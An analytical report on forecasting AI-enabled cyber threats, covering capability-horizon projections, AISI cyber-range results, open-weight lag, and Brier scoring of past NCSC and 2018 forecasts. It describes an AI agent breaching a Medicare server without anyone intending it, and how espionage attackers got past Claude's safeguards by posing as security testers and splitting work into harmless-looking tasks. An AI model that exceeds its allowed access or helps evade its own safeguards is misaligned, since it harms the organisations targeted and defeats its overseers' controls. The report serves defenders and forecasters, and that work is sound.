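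*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents, treats it as unsettled whether human time on a benchmark task corresponds to human time on messier real work. It also reports that only one of about fifteen well-known agent benchmarks gave clean human times for each difficulty level. So for many categories of security risk, nobody could calculate a horizon. Phishing is especially hard to measure this way, because a good message takes a person a few minutes to write and its success depends on who reads it.

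### Projecting the trend

If horizons grow exponentially, they form a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and the slope of the line gives the doubling time. The method doesn't build this growth in, because release dates play no part in calculating the horizons. The projection is:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

H₀ is the horizon now, t is the number of months ahead and d is the doubling time in months.

AISI applies the method to hacking tasks such as reverse engineering and attacking websites. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had an estimated 80% chance of completing tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes. AISI's estimate of the doubling time fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026.

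The next table projects a 16-minute horizon at each rate. The last row uses AISI's calculation from METR's software tasks, also at 80% reliability.

| Doubling time | After 12 months | After 24 months | Time until the horizon reaches 8 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 months | 45 minutes | 2.1 hours | 39 months |
| 4.7 months | 94 minutes | 9.2 hours | 23 months |
| 4.2 months (software) | 116 minutes | 14 hours | 21 months |

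Projections from the two AISI rates differ by a factor of two after one year and by more than four after two years. By then, a defender who planned around the slower rate would be preparing for a different kind of attacker from the one projected at the faster rate. Nguyen and Fithian's result makes even the first year's figures hard to interpret, because 16 minutes lies in the range where making a task longer adds little difficulty. That finding comes from software tasks, though, and may not hold for hacking.

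Progress probably sped up less abruptly than AISI's two estimates suggest. AISI had called its 8-month doubling time an upper bound and based it on data going back to early 2023. The data for the 4.7-month estimate starts in late 2024, when reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, first appeared. A separate analysis, *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, found a doubling time of about 5 months on five other sets of tasks, so the faster rate doesn't seem to be specific to AISI's tests.

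The trend also doesn't depend on any single model. When AISI left out one model at a time, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which would put the one-year projection between 84 and 122 minutes. This range reflects only the choice of models. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which projects METR's trend to tasks as long as a working year, notes a similar limit in its own error bands, which come from resampling the models and don't include uncertainty about the tasks.

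OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to a restricted group, then did substantially better than either trend. AISI wrote in May 2026 that it couldn't yet tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. It described its fitted curve as neither a prediction nor a law. Since both models were ahead of both trends, it would make more sense for planning to treat 4.7 months as the slow case than to average it with 8.

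### When models outgrow the test

To measure its horizons, AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A model often does better with more tokens because it can try more approaches and correct more mistakes. The fixed limit makes old and new models comparable, but the resulting horizons understate what a determined attacker could do with more tokens.

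AISI can't simply lift the cap, because the newest models would then solve nearly every task, and AISI could no longer calculate their horizons. Only six of its tasks take a human eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Even with the cap, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and did the same with the sixth once AISI removed the cap.

This is a ceiling effect. The method can estimate a model's horizon only if the model sometimes fails. If a model never fails a 12-hour task, the results would look the same whether its horizon was 15 hours or 500. AISI's estimates for the two models therefore have very large upper error bars.

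The six long tasks are also the least certain part of the scale. AISI timed human experts on over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest, but it had only a few human times for the longest six. If those six suit AI unusually well, the newest horizons are too high. A different six might have shown slower or faster progress.

METR ran into the same problem. According to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), even its enlarged set of tasks was nearly saturated. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the results had also become more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older models. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, so at a doubling time of 4.2 months it moves a forecast by only about six weeks.

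The more serious loss is information about the trend itself. *The Customer Is the Builder* follows METR's rule of leaving out any model with a horizon above 16 hours when fitting the line. This keeps out unreliable numbers, but it also removes the models most likely to reveal a change of pace. METR's chart ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026.

### Simulated networks

AISI measures longer attacks on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for testing attacks safely. A short hacking challenge tests one skill at a time, while a range requires a model to chain dozens of actions and recover when one fails. AISI didn't use ranges to calculate horizons because it had only two in May.

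The first range, The Last Ones, represents an attack on a small company with about 20 machines. It has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the steps are grouped into nine milestones, so a failed run still shows how far the model got. The second range, Cooling Tower, involves an industrial control system. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports tests of seven models on the two ranges. Multiplying the token budget brought a similar gain in performance each time, with no sign of levelling off.

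| Results published | Range | Model | Runs that completed the attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| April 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | None |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
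| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

No model had completed The Last Ones before April. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed on Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the office part of the network, so the failure shows little about its skill with industrial equipment.

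The rise from 3 to 6 successes in ten runs between versions of Mythos Preview could be partly luck, since a model with a true success rate of 50% would succeed three or fewer times in ten runs about one time in six. Solving Cooling Tower for the first time is better evidence of improvement.

Both of these networks were easy targets, with planted weaknesses and no defences. AISI therefore built Zero Energy, the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it has stronger security controls and no planted route in. The models had to gain administrative control of the research part of the network without hints from AISI. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that they formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. AISI hadn't seen this kind of behaviour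 on its earlier ranges.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, as Constantin confirms in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra also began 12 runs, but an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the last one. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 runs about 5% of the time, so 12 successes don't prove that a model never fails.

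The newer model was also faster and cheaper. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*, reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. At the median cost, an attacker with a fixed budget could now afford about two and a half times as many attempts, but a forecaster who recorded only whether each model solved the range would miss this difference.

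Faisal reports that experts had spent five months building Zero Energy. AISI expected it to last "for a lot longer", as quoted in Shanklin (2026), *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI's staff measure this progress professionally and still underestimated it.

The jump from no successes to only successes makes the change look more sudden than it probably was. A range counts only a complete attack as a success, so a model that is slightly too weak for one step fails every time. The security company Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on many separate challenges involving real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, and that neither model solved any in the top "elite" class. These results confirm a large improvement but leave plenty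 of room for more. Forecasters can learn more about the pace of change from a set of challenges like this, because models become able to solve different challenges at different times.

### From capability to spread

Most attackers can't freely use the strongest models, which companies keep on their own servers with safeguards and monitoring. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run it privately. Users can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take it back. The time open-weight models take to match the best closed ones is therefore a rough estimate of how long defenders have before a capability becomes available to almost anyone.

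In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months at hacking, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It compared each open model with the earlier closed model it most resembled. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a closed model from February on short tasks but got only as far as one from the previous November on cyber ranges.

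To forecast spread, an analyst adds the lag to the forecast for closed models. If L is the lag, the open-weight horizon at any time is:

H(t − L) = H₀ × 2^((t − L)/d)

When progress speeds up, the gap in ability between closed and open-weight models can grow even if the lag in months stays constant. Suppose the best closed models have a 16-minute horizon today, and open-weight models match them four to seven months later. If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, closed models reach 94 minutes after a year, when open-weight models are at 33 to 52 minutes. Open-weight models then reach 94 minutes in months 16 to 19. If the horizon doubles only every 8 months, closed models are at 45 minutes after a year and open-weight models are at 25 to 32.

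The July estimate was limited because AISI could measure the lag only for skills that open-weight models had already matched. No open-weight model had yet matched the large jump by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and AISI said its result didn't predict whether any would.

Open-weight models have since partly caught up. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came out in October 2026 and became downloadable in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares it with Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new ranges with stronger security than The Last Ones. On one of them, Kimi completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*. The July estimate of a 4 to 7 month gap would have predicted a match between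 October 2026 and January 2027, so it held up well in this case. AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held.

Other measurements give somewhat different lags. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index of hacking ability from the research group Epoch AI, on which the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3. The lag also varies by skill. In NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers measured how well models turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, beat GLM-5.2 but couldn't manage the hardest levels. An analyst concerned with one attack stage should use the lag for that stage if there is one.

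Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 solved Zero Energy. Counting 4 to 7 months from AISI's announcement on 1 December gives a forecast that an open-weight model will solve it between April and July 2027. The count should start a little earlier, because the OpenAI models existed before AISI published its results. Checking the forecast would also require a fixed token budget and a pass mark, such as five successes in ten runs.

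Price affects how far a skill spreads after release. At advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on a range cost about $85 with either of two closed Claude models, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is also open-weight. V4-Pro was weaker on the ranges, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Claude run. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC has linked a recent rise in AI-assisted attacks to cheap open models and to illegal resellers of access to other models, so some spread also happens without open weights.

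### What ranges leave out about real networks

A company can't use the Zero Energy result to estimate its own chance of being breached. The range had automatic protection on its machines, but no security team watched for intruders and no human or AI responded to alerts. In a real company, someone might have cut the attacker off during the 15 hours that a typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took. AISI's earlier ranges had no penalty for setting off alarms.

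Zorz lists further limits from AISI's technical report. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. It had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it didn't work well inside the simulation. The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into internet-facing machines, so they skipped part of the attack that AISI meant to test.

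Some differences probably made the range harder than a real network. Zero Energy had no employees to deceive and none of the forgotten old systems that most companies have. AISI also thinks that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could improve the results. Most companies now rely on cloud services, which the range didn't include, and it's hard to say whether leaving them out made the range harder or easier. The net effect of these differences is unclear, so "12 out of 12" can't be converted into a probability that an attack on a hospital or a bank would succeed.

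The largest gap in these tests is the lack of defenders. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends including active defenders, and AISI has said it plans ranges with monitoring and live incident response. But a security team may not notice an attack. The US cybersecurity agency CISA sent human testers to attack two critical infrastructure organisations, and the testers gained control of the main network at both. Only one organisation's security team detected and contained the initial intrusion, according to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026). A forecast for real networks therefore needs estimates of how often an AI attacker sets off an alarm and how often somebody acts on the alarm in time.

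## Checking past forecasts against events

The most direct test of a forecasting method is to compare its old predictions with what happened. This is hard in AI security because few forecasters specified what would prove them right or wrong. Whoever scores a forecast has to choose those criteria first, and that choice can change whether the forecast counts as correct.

### How to score a forecast

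Scoring a forecast requires a fixed claim, a deadline and agreement on what kind of evidence counts. In May 2025, the NCSC judged that the development of fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyberattacks was "unlikely to 2027", which leaves all three unclear. "Development" could mean that such an attack has become possible or that somebody has carried one out. "To 2027" could mean until the start of that year or until the end. It is also unclear whose evidence would count, and victims of espionage often never learn that anyone broke in.

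A version that people could score might read: "By 31 December 2027, a government, an AI company or a victim will publish evidence that an attacker used AI to break into a defended network and steal data, with no human making decisions after choosing the target." Other versions would be just as reasonable. Someone who writes one after the event may be tempted to pick the wording that gives the answer they want, so it is safer to score several versions and show them all.

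The usual measure is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier:

score = (probability given − outcome)²

For a Brier score, the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 1 for the worst possible one. Brier's original version adds the errors for both outcomes, which doubles the score for a yes-or-no question, so scores from different studies aren't always comparable. On the British probability yardstick, "unlikely" means 25% to 35%, and 30% is the natural reading.

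| Probability given | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 35% | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A forecaster who gives the attack a 30% chance scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if it happens and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 if it doesn't. The outcome affects the score much more than the choice of a number within the range.

One result can't show whether "unlikely" was a good judgement, since events with a 30% chance should happen fairly often. If an agency calls ten events unlikely, meaning a 30% chance, and three of them happen, its average Brier score (where lower is better) is 0.21, compared with 0.25 for saying 50% every time. If five happen, its average rises to 0.29, which is worse than saying 50%. Few bodies have published enough clear forecasts about AI and security for anyone to calculate such an average.

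### The 2018 scenarios

Brundage and colleagues' 2018 scenarios can't be given Brier scores because they came without probabilities. The scenarios were presented as illustrations, "not intended to be definitive forecasts". Brundage and colleagues warned that some might not be technically possible within five years, while others were already happening in a limited form. Checking how many came true is still worthwhile because people often cite the work as a successful prediction.

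The next table covers three predicted uses of AI from each domain. "Happened" means someone did what was described, "partly" means an important element was missing, and "not seen" means there is no well-known public case. The five-year horizon ended in February 2023.

| Domain | Predicted use | Verdict | Closest real event | Within five years? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digital | Impersonating someone in a video call | Happened | Hong Kong fraud, early 2024 | No |
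| Digital | Estimating what victims can pay | Partly | A criminal used AI to set ransoms from stolen financial records, reported August 2025 | No |
| Digital | Ransomware that keeps adding AI-found exploits and infects hundreds of millions of devices | Not seen | None | No |
| Physical | A cleaning robot carries a bomb to a minister | Not seen | None | No |
| Physical | Self-aiming guns that need less skill | Partly | Killing of an Iranian nuclear scientist with a remote-controlled, AI-assisted machine gun, November 2020 | Yes |
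| Physical | One person attacks with many autonomous drones | Partly | Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases with 117 drones, June 2025 | No |
| Political | Analysing mass-collected data for surveillance | Happened | Police system in Xinjiang, China, already in use by early 2018 | Yes |
| Political | Manipulated videos | Happened | Fake video of Ukraine's president telling soldiers to surrender, March 2022 | Yes |
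| Political | Targeted propaganda | Partly | Covert campaigns that OpenAI disrupted, reported May 2024 | No |

Seven of the nine forecast events happened at least in part, but only three did so on time, and one of those was already under way. The forecast dates were mostly too early.

Each partial match lacked part of what was forecast. The gun in Iran belonged to a state intelligence service, so it gave no new power to unskilled people. Ukraine's drones reportedly used AI when they lost their signal, but each had its own operator. The campaigns OpenAI disrupted produced plenty of text but attracted little attention.

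No physical prediction came fully true, probably partly because much of robotics, as Brundage and colleagues had noted, was changing far more slowly than image recognition or games. Some predictions were also worded in ways that made them easier to fulfil. Any forged video of a politician counts as "manipulated videos", but the cleaning robot story would require a robot to murder a minister. Choosing nine other uses could therefore produce a very different tally.

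The 2019 UCL ranking covered the next 15 years, so nobody can fully judge it until 2034. Its delegates put audio and video impersonation first, and the Hong Kong fraud is good evidence that they were right to take it seriously. They also put driverless vehicles used as weapons in the top group, but no well-known attack has followed. They placed learning-based cyberattacks in the middle, which now looks too low given how well models find software flaws. But a ranking can't be wrong about any single crime, so a proper test would require choosing a measure, such as money lost or people harmed by 2034, and checking whether the order matches.

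### The NCSC's judgements, 2024 to 2026

The NCSC's forecasts are easier to score because most of them use the yardstick and have a deadline. The next table lists judgements from its January 2024 and May 2025 assessments and from the annual review it published on 3 November 2026.

| Published | Judgement | Term | Deadline | Result by early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2024 | Attackers achieve more advanced uses of AI | Unlikely | Before 2025 | No well-known public case, so a score of 0.09 |
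| January 2024 | AI increases the volume and impact of attacks | Almost certain | January 2026 | Hard to separate from other causes |
| May 2025 | Fully automated advanced attacks | Unlikely | "To 2027" | Depends on the reading |
| May 2025 | AI further shortens the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its exploitation | Almost certain | 2027 | Needs an agreed measure |
| November 2026 | Attackers use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure | Highly likely | 2028 | Open |
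| November 2026 | China, Russia and other states routinely use AI in cyber operations for geopolitical goals | Highly likely | 2028 | Open |

The expectation that AI will mainly improve existing methods of attack has hardly changed across the three publications. AsiaOne's *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* (2026) reports that, in the 2026 review, the NCSC considered such improvements more likely than the discovery of new vulnerabilities. Constantin's *NCSC annual review* (2026) adds that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways: attacks on public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, or attacks on remote services.

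That figure fits the forecast but is weak evidence for it, because the four categories describe how attackers get in, regardless of how much of the work AI did. A phishing email written by AI still counts as phishing, and a flaw that a model found in a public website still counts as a flaw in a public-facing application.

In January 2024, the NCSC also said that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks would indicate that attackers had harnessed AI effectively. Its own annual counts, which run from September to August, are a poor test of this.

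| Year ending August | Reports received | Incidents needing support | Nationally significant incidents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 1,957 | 430 | 89 |
| 2025 | 1,727 | 429 | 204 |
| 2026 | 1,831 | 337 | 80 |

The number of nationally significant incidents more than doubled and then fell below its starting level. AI was improving throughout, so something else must have influenced the numbers, such as which companies criminals attacked or how many victims asked for help. The forecast would have looked strongly supported in 2025 and unsupported a year later. Investigators could test it better by recording whether they found signs of AI use in each case.

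The same problem affects the NCSC's latest warning. *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* (Woollacott, 2026) quotes the agency's head, Richard Horne, on "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. "Real prospect" isn't on the yardstick, and Horne didn't specify which incidents he meant. If he meant nationally significant ones, the rise would have to be larger than the 115 added in 2025, so the count for the year ending August 2027 would have to exceed 195.

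### How a forecast changes as people repeat it

Anyone collecting old forecasts from the news also has to check the original wording. RUSI reported Horne's earlier warning, from June 2026, as a judgement that attackers would "likely" exploit known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028. The summary above Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* replaced "likely" with "will".

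In November, Constantin reported that AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure was "highly likely". AsiaOne wrote that Britain would "likely" face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, but its headline left out the uncertainty. ABC News ran a similar headline, *UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure by 2028, official says* (2026). The next table shows how much the wording would affect the score.

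| Wording | Probability | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Will | 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Highly likely | 85% | 0.02 | 0.72 |
| Likely | 65% | 0.12 | 0.42 |

The two news stories contradict each other if read strictly. A ransomware attack with AI-powered malware is one kind of AI cyberattack, so it can't be more probable than an AI cyberattack of any kind. The simplest explanation is that the journalists used "likely" in its everyday sense.

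The deadline also varies. "By 2028" might mean before the year begins or before it ends. The NCSC's own announcement, *Cyber chief*, has "within two years" in its headline, which points to November 2028. Forecasters who want to record the judgement should start from the NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, a fuller assessment with projections to 2028, and note the version and date they used.

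"AI-powered malware" needs a definition too. It could mean malware written with a model's help, which criminals were already selling in 2025, or malware that queries a model while it runs, like the data-stealing program Ukraine's computer emergency team reported in July 2025. The forecast is close to certain under the first definition and much more informative under the second.

### Did anyone automate a whole attack?

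The best-documented test of the NCSC's May 2025 judgement came six months later. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They succeeded in a small number of cases.

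The attackers got around Claude's safeguards by pretending to be security testers and dividing the work into tasks that looked harmless. Claude then did most of the reconnaissance, looked for weaknesses, tested stolen passwords and sorted through the data. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each campaign, for example to approve the move from reconnaissance to exploitation.

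The attack wasn't fully automated. A person had to catch the model's mistakes, such as reports of obtaining passwords that didn't work. As the NCSC had predicted, skilled attackers still needed to be involved.

Asking whether attacks are fully automatic misses most of the change. If people do only 10% to 20% of the work, the same team could in principle run five to ten times as many campaigns, which would matter to defenders.

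The case also only partly supports the NCSC's reasoning about who would benefit and why. The NCSC expected capable states to lead, which fits, but it seems to have been wrong about what was holding attackers back. In 2024 it described the main barriers to scaling AI attacks as primarily related to data, and in 2025 it still listed quality training data among the things a state would need to harness AI's full potential. The espionage group used a commercial product and mostly ordinary, freely available hacking tools.

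Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* of August 2025 describes someone in Britain who sold ransomware for $400 to $1,200 and apparently couldn't have written its difficult parts without Claude. The NCSC had expected capable groups to build such tools and sell them to novices, but here the seller was a novice.

The campaign also went against a 2018 prediction by Brundage and colleagues that attacks using AI would be harder to attribute because attackers could stay anonymous. This group used an account with a company that could read its sessions, which gave investigators evidence they wouldn't normally have. Attackers who run open-weight models on their own machines leave no such evidence, so the prediction may hold better for them.

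No human directed the Medicare and Hugging Face intrusions of mid-2026. Whether they count as "attacks" depends on whether the term requires a human attacker, and the Medicare agent's limited access to files might not qualify as "advanced" anyway.

Tests are a third kind of evidence. Models have completed whole attacks on AISI's simulated networks, which no one was defending. The tests show that the capability exists, but not whether any attacker has used it. The next table scores the NCSC's forecast at 30% under each reading.

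| Reading of the forecast | Best evidence | Outcome so far | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A model can complete a long attack in a test | AISI's simulated networks, from April 2026 | Happened | 0.49 |
| An AI system breaches a real network with no human direction | Medicare and Hugging Face, June and July 2026 | Happened, if these were advanced enough | 0.49 |
| An attacker automates an entire advanced operation | Espionage campaign, September 2025 | Fell short | 0.09 if nothing else qualifies before the deadline |

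The third reading is the most natural, because the NCSC was writing about threat actors and added that skilled ones would have to stay involved. On that reading, the forecast was still consistent with the public evidence, with between four weeks and thirteen months remaining. The NCSC also warned in the same assessment that "technical surprise is likely".

A test can easily be mistaken for a real attack. In August 2025, the security company ESET announced that it had found the first AI-powered ransomware, which it called PromptLock. The program turned out to be a prototype from researchers at New York University, so anyone who had counted it as an attack would have had to remove it from the count.

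In late October 2026, according to AsiaOne, governments and companies rushed out security updates after AI helped find two critical flaws in a programming language that 70% of websites depend on. The flaws could in theory let an outsider control a web server without a password, but nobody is known to have exploited them. The discovery is strong evidence about what AI can find, but it should be counted separately from attacks.

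### Surveys built on risk categories

Surveys can produce forecasts that are better suited to scoring, because the organisers write the questions in advance and ask many people the same thing. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with a strong record on other forecasting questions).

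The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year. If AI gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a written test of laboratory problem-solving, the estimate rose to 1.5%. With screening of synthetic DNA orders and stronger protections on AI models, it fell to 0.4%.

Most of the experts expected no model to match the virologists before 2030. OpenAI's o3 matched them in April 2025, within months of the survey. The experts were off by more than four and a half years on a question they could have checked almost immediately, which suggests that few of them had been following the latest models' test results.

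The experts' estimates of the risk itself may never be testable. If the true risk of the kind of epidemic they were forecasting is 1.5% a year, the chance of ten years without one is 86%. If it is 0.3% a year, the chance is 97%. Ten years without an epidemic would therefore do little to show which figure is right, and a single epidemic could have a cause unrelated to AI. The early arrival of the capability is a reason to use the higher estimate, but only if the experts were right about the link between doing well on a written test and building a real weapon.

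The AI 2025 Forecasts survey, by the research group AI Digest, covered a single year and had more than 400 participants. They predicted test scores and the risk levels OpenAI would assign to its own models. At the time, OpenAI's scorecard covered cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and its second-highest risk level was "High".

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework's categories, so there was no longer a persuasion rating to predict. In July, it rated ChatGPT Agent "High" for biology and chemistry as a precaution, without definite proof that the model was that capable. A forecaster who judged the model's abilities correctly could still have predicted the wrong rating by misjudging how cautious the company would be.

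OpenAI gave its first "High" cybersecurity rating to GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, about five weeks after the survey year ended. A forecaster who had put a 70% chance on that rating happening in 2025 would get a squared error of 0.49, while one who had said 10% would get 0.01 (lower is better), even though the first may well have understood the trend better. Asking for a probability for each of several years, or for the date itself, avoids rewarding a few weeks of luck.

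### Events that had no category

Scoring can reveal mistakes only in forecasts that somebody made. No widely cited government forecast gave a probability that an AI agent would break into a health agency's website on its own initiative, so the Medicare case doesn't lower anyone's score.

The categories are a large part of the reason these forecasts left out harm that AI systems cause without an attacker. Brundage and colleagues had excluded accidents, so they mentioned flaws in the goals of autonomous systems only as a weakness that an attacker might exploit. The NCSC's 2024 table had categories only for types of attacker.

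Forecasters had most of the information they needed. For years, researchers had described systems pursuing goals in unwanted ways, and companies were giving agents access to the internet. A simple question such as "How likely is it that an AI system will gain unauthorised access to an outside organisation's computers, although nobody intended it to?" would have covered the case. A forecaster who answered 5% would have scored 0.90, a bad result that would at least have prompted a review.

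Progress in factoring large numbers was a different kind of forecasting miss. RSA, a widely used encryption method, relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers whose product is a given large number. Researchers measure progress on a public list of challenge numbers, and the record had stood at 829 bits since 2020. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that the record was broken twice in September 2026. Eric Lu of Cognition factored an 862-bit number with the company's Devin agent, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with Claude.

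By the standard formula for the best known factoring method, an 896-bit number takes roughly seven times as much work to factor as an 829-bit one. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics chips and used otherwise idle machines, without needing a new mathematical idea. The obstacle was tedious engineering that few people had bothered to do, so a forecaster watching for a mathematical breakthrough would have missed this advance.

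This event has no obvious place in lists of attack stages, because there was no victim, nobody delivered malware, and the people involved weren't criminals. It would fit only once somebody used a broken key to get into a system. The NCSC's 2025 assessment mentioned weak encryption only as a careless practice that exposes AI systems, not as something AI might help to break.

The consequences could still be widespread, because breaking one method of encryption exposes every system that relies on it, whereas a stolen password usually opens only one. Weis said that many organisations with large fleets of graphics chips could now break 1,024-bit keys, which standards bodies retired years ago but some old equipment still uses. By the same formula, breaking a 1,024-bit key would take about 30 times as much work as the 896-bit record.

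A category for defences that many systems share would have helped, and factoring records would be an unusually good way to track it. Anyone can check a factoring result by multiplying the two primes, without trusting a company's account or arguing about definitions.

### Learning from what nearly happened

Serious cases are still rare, so analysts can also learn from how past events might have gone differently. Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy proposed a two-step method for this in *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory* (2020). Analysts first collect real incidents and sort them by whether someone caused the harm on purpose (descriptive analysis). They then consider how the same incidents could have turned out worse (counterfactual analysis).

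The idea resembles the study of near misses in aviation. When two planes pass too close to each other, nobody dies and a count of crashes would leave the event out, but investigators treat it as a warning because a small change could have killed hundreds of people.

Applied to the Medicare case, the first step would record an unintended breach by an agent, limited access to files, and a warning that sat unread for almost 36 hours. An analyst would then change one fact at a time:

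- If the server had also held patients' claims, the agent might have copied medical records.
- If the agent had been able to alter the published statistics, researchers and officials might have relied on false figures.
- If OpenAI hadn't reviewed its training and evaluation runs, the agency might never have learned of the breach.
- If a hundred copies of the agent had been doing similar research, several governments might have had the same problem in the same week.

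Each of these can become a forecast with a claim, a date and a source of evidence. From the last one, for example, a forecaster could ask whether, by the end of 2027, agents from a single developer will breach systems in three or more countries within one month. Forecasters can use the method this way to propose categories that no incident has yet filled.

The main weakness of inventing variations on past incidents is that anyone with enough imagination can turn any incident into a catastrophe. It helps to change only one fact at a time and to check whether the changed fact was already true somewhere else. Many public agencies keep personal records on servers connected to the internet, so a variation that assumes this deserves more weight than one that needs four unlikely changes. The method doesn't produce probabilities, so a forecaster would still have to estimate them and wait for outcomes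 before the estimates could be scored.

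## Turning categories into thresholds, laws and official advice

Companies and governments usually have to act on a forecast before anyone can check its accuracy. One solution is to decide in advance what they will do if AI reaches a certain ability. They define the harm they want to prevent, set a capability threshold, choose a test for it, and specify a duty that applies once a model crosses it.

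OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for hacking. For the lower one, "High", the four steps are:

1. **Harm:** OpenAI considers only severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.
2. **Threshold:** the model removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks. It could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws.
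3. **Test:** the model takes automated tests with pass marks that OpenAI has set beforehand. If the results are unclear, human experts investigate further.
4. **Duty:** OpenAI must protect the model against theft. It must also have safeguards against misuse before releasing the model, and safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before using it widely inside the company.

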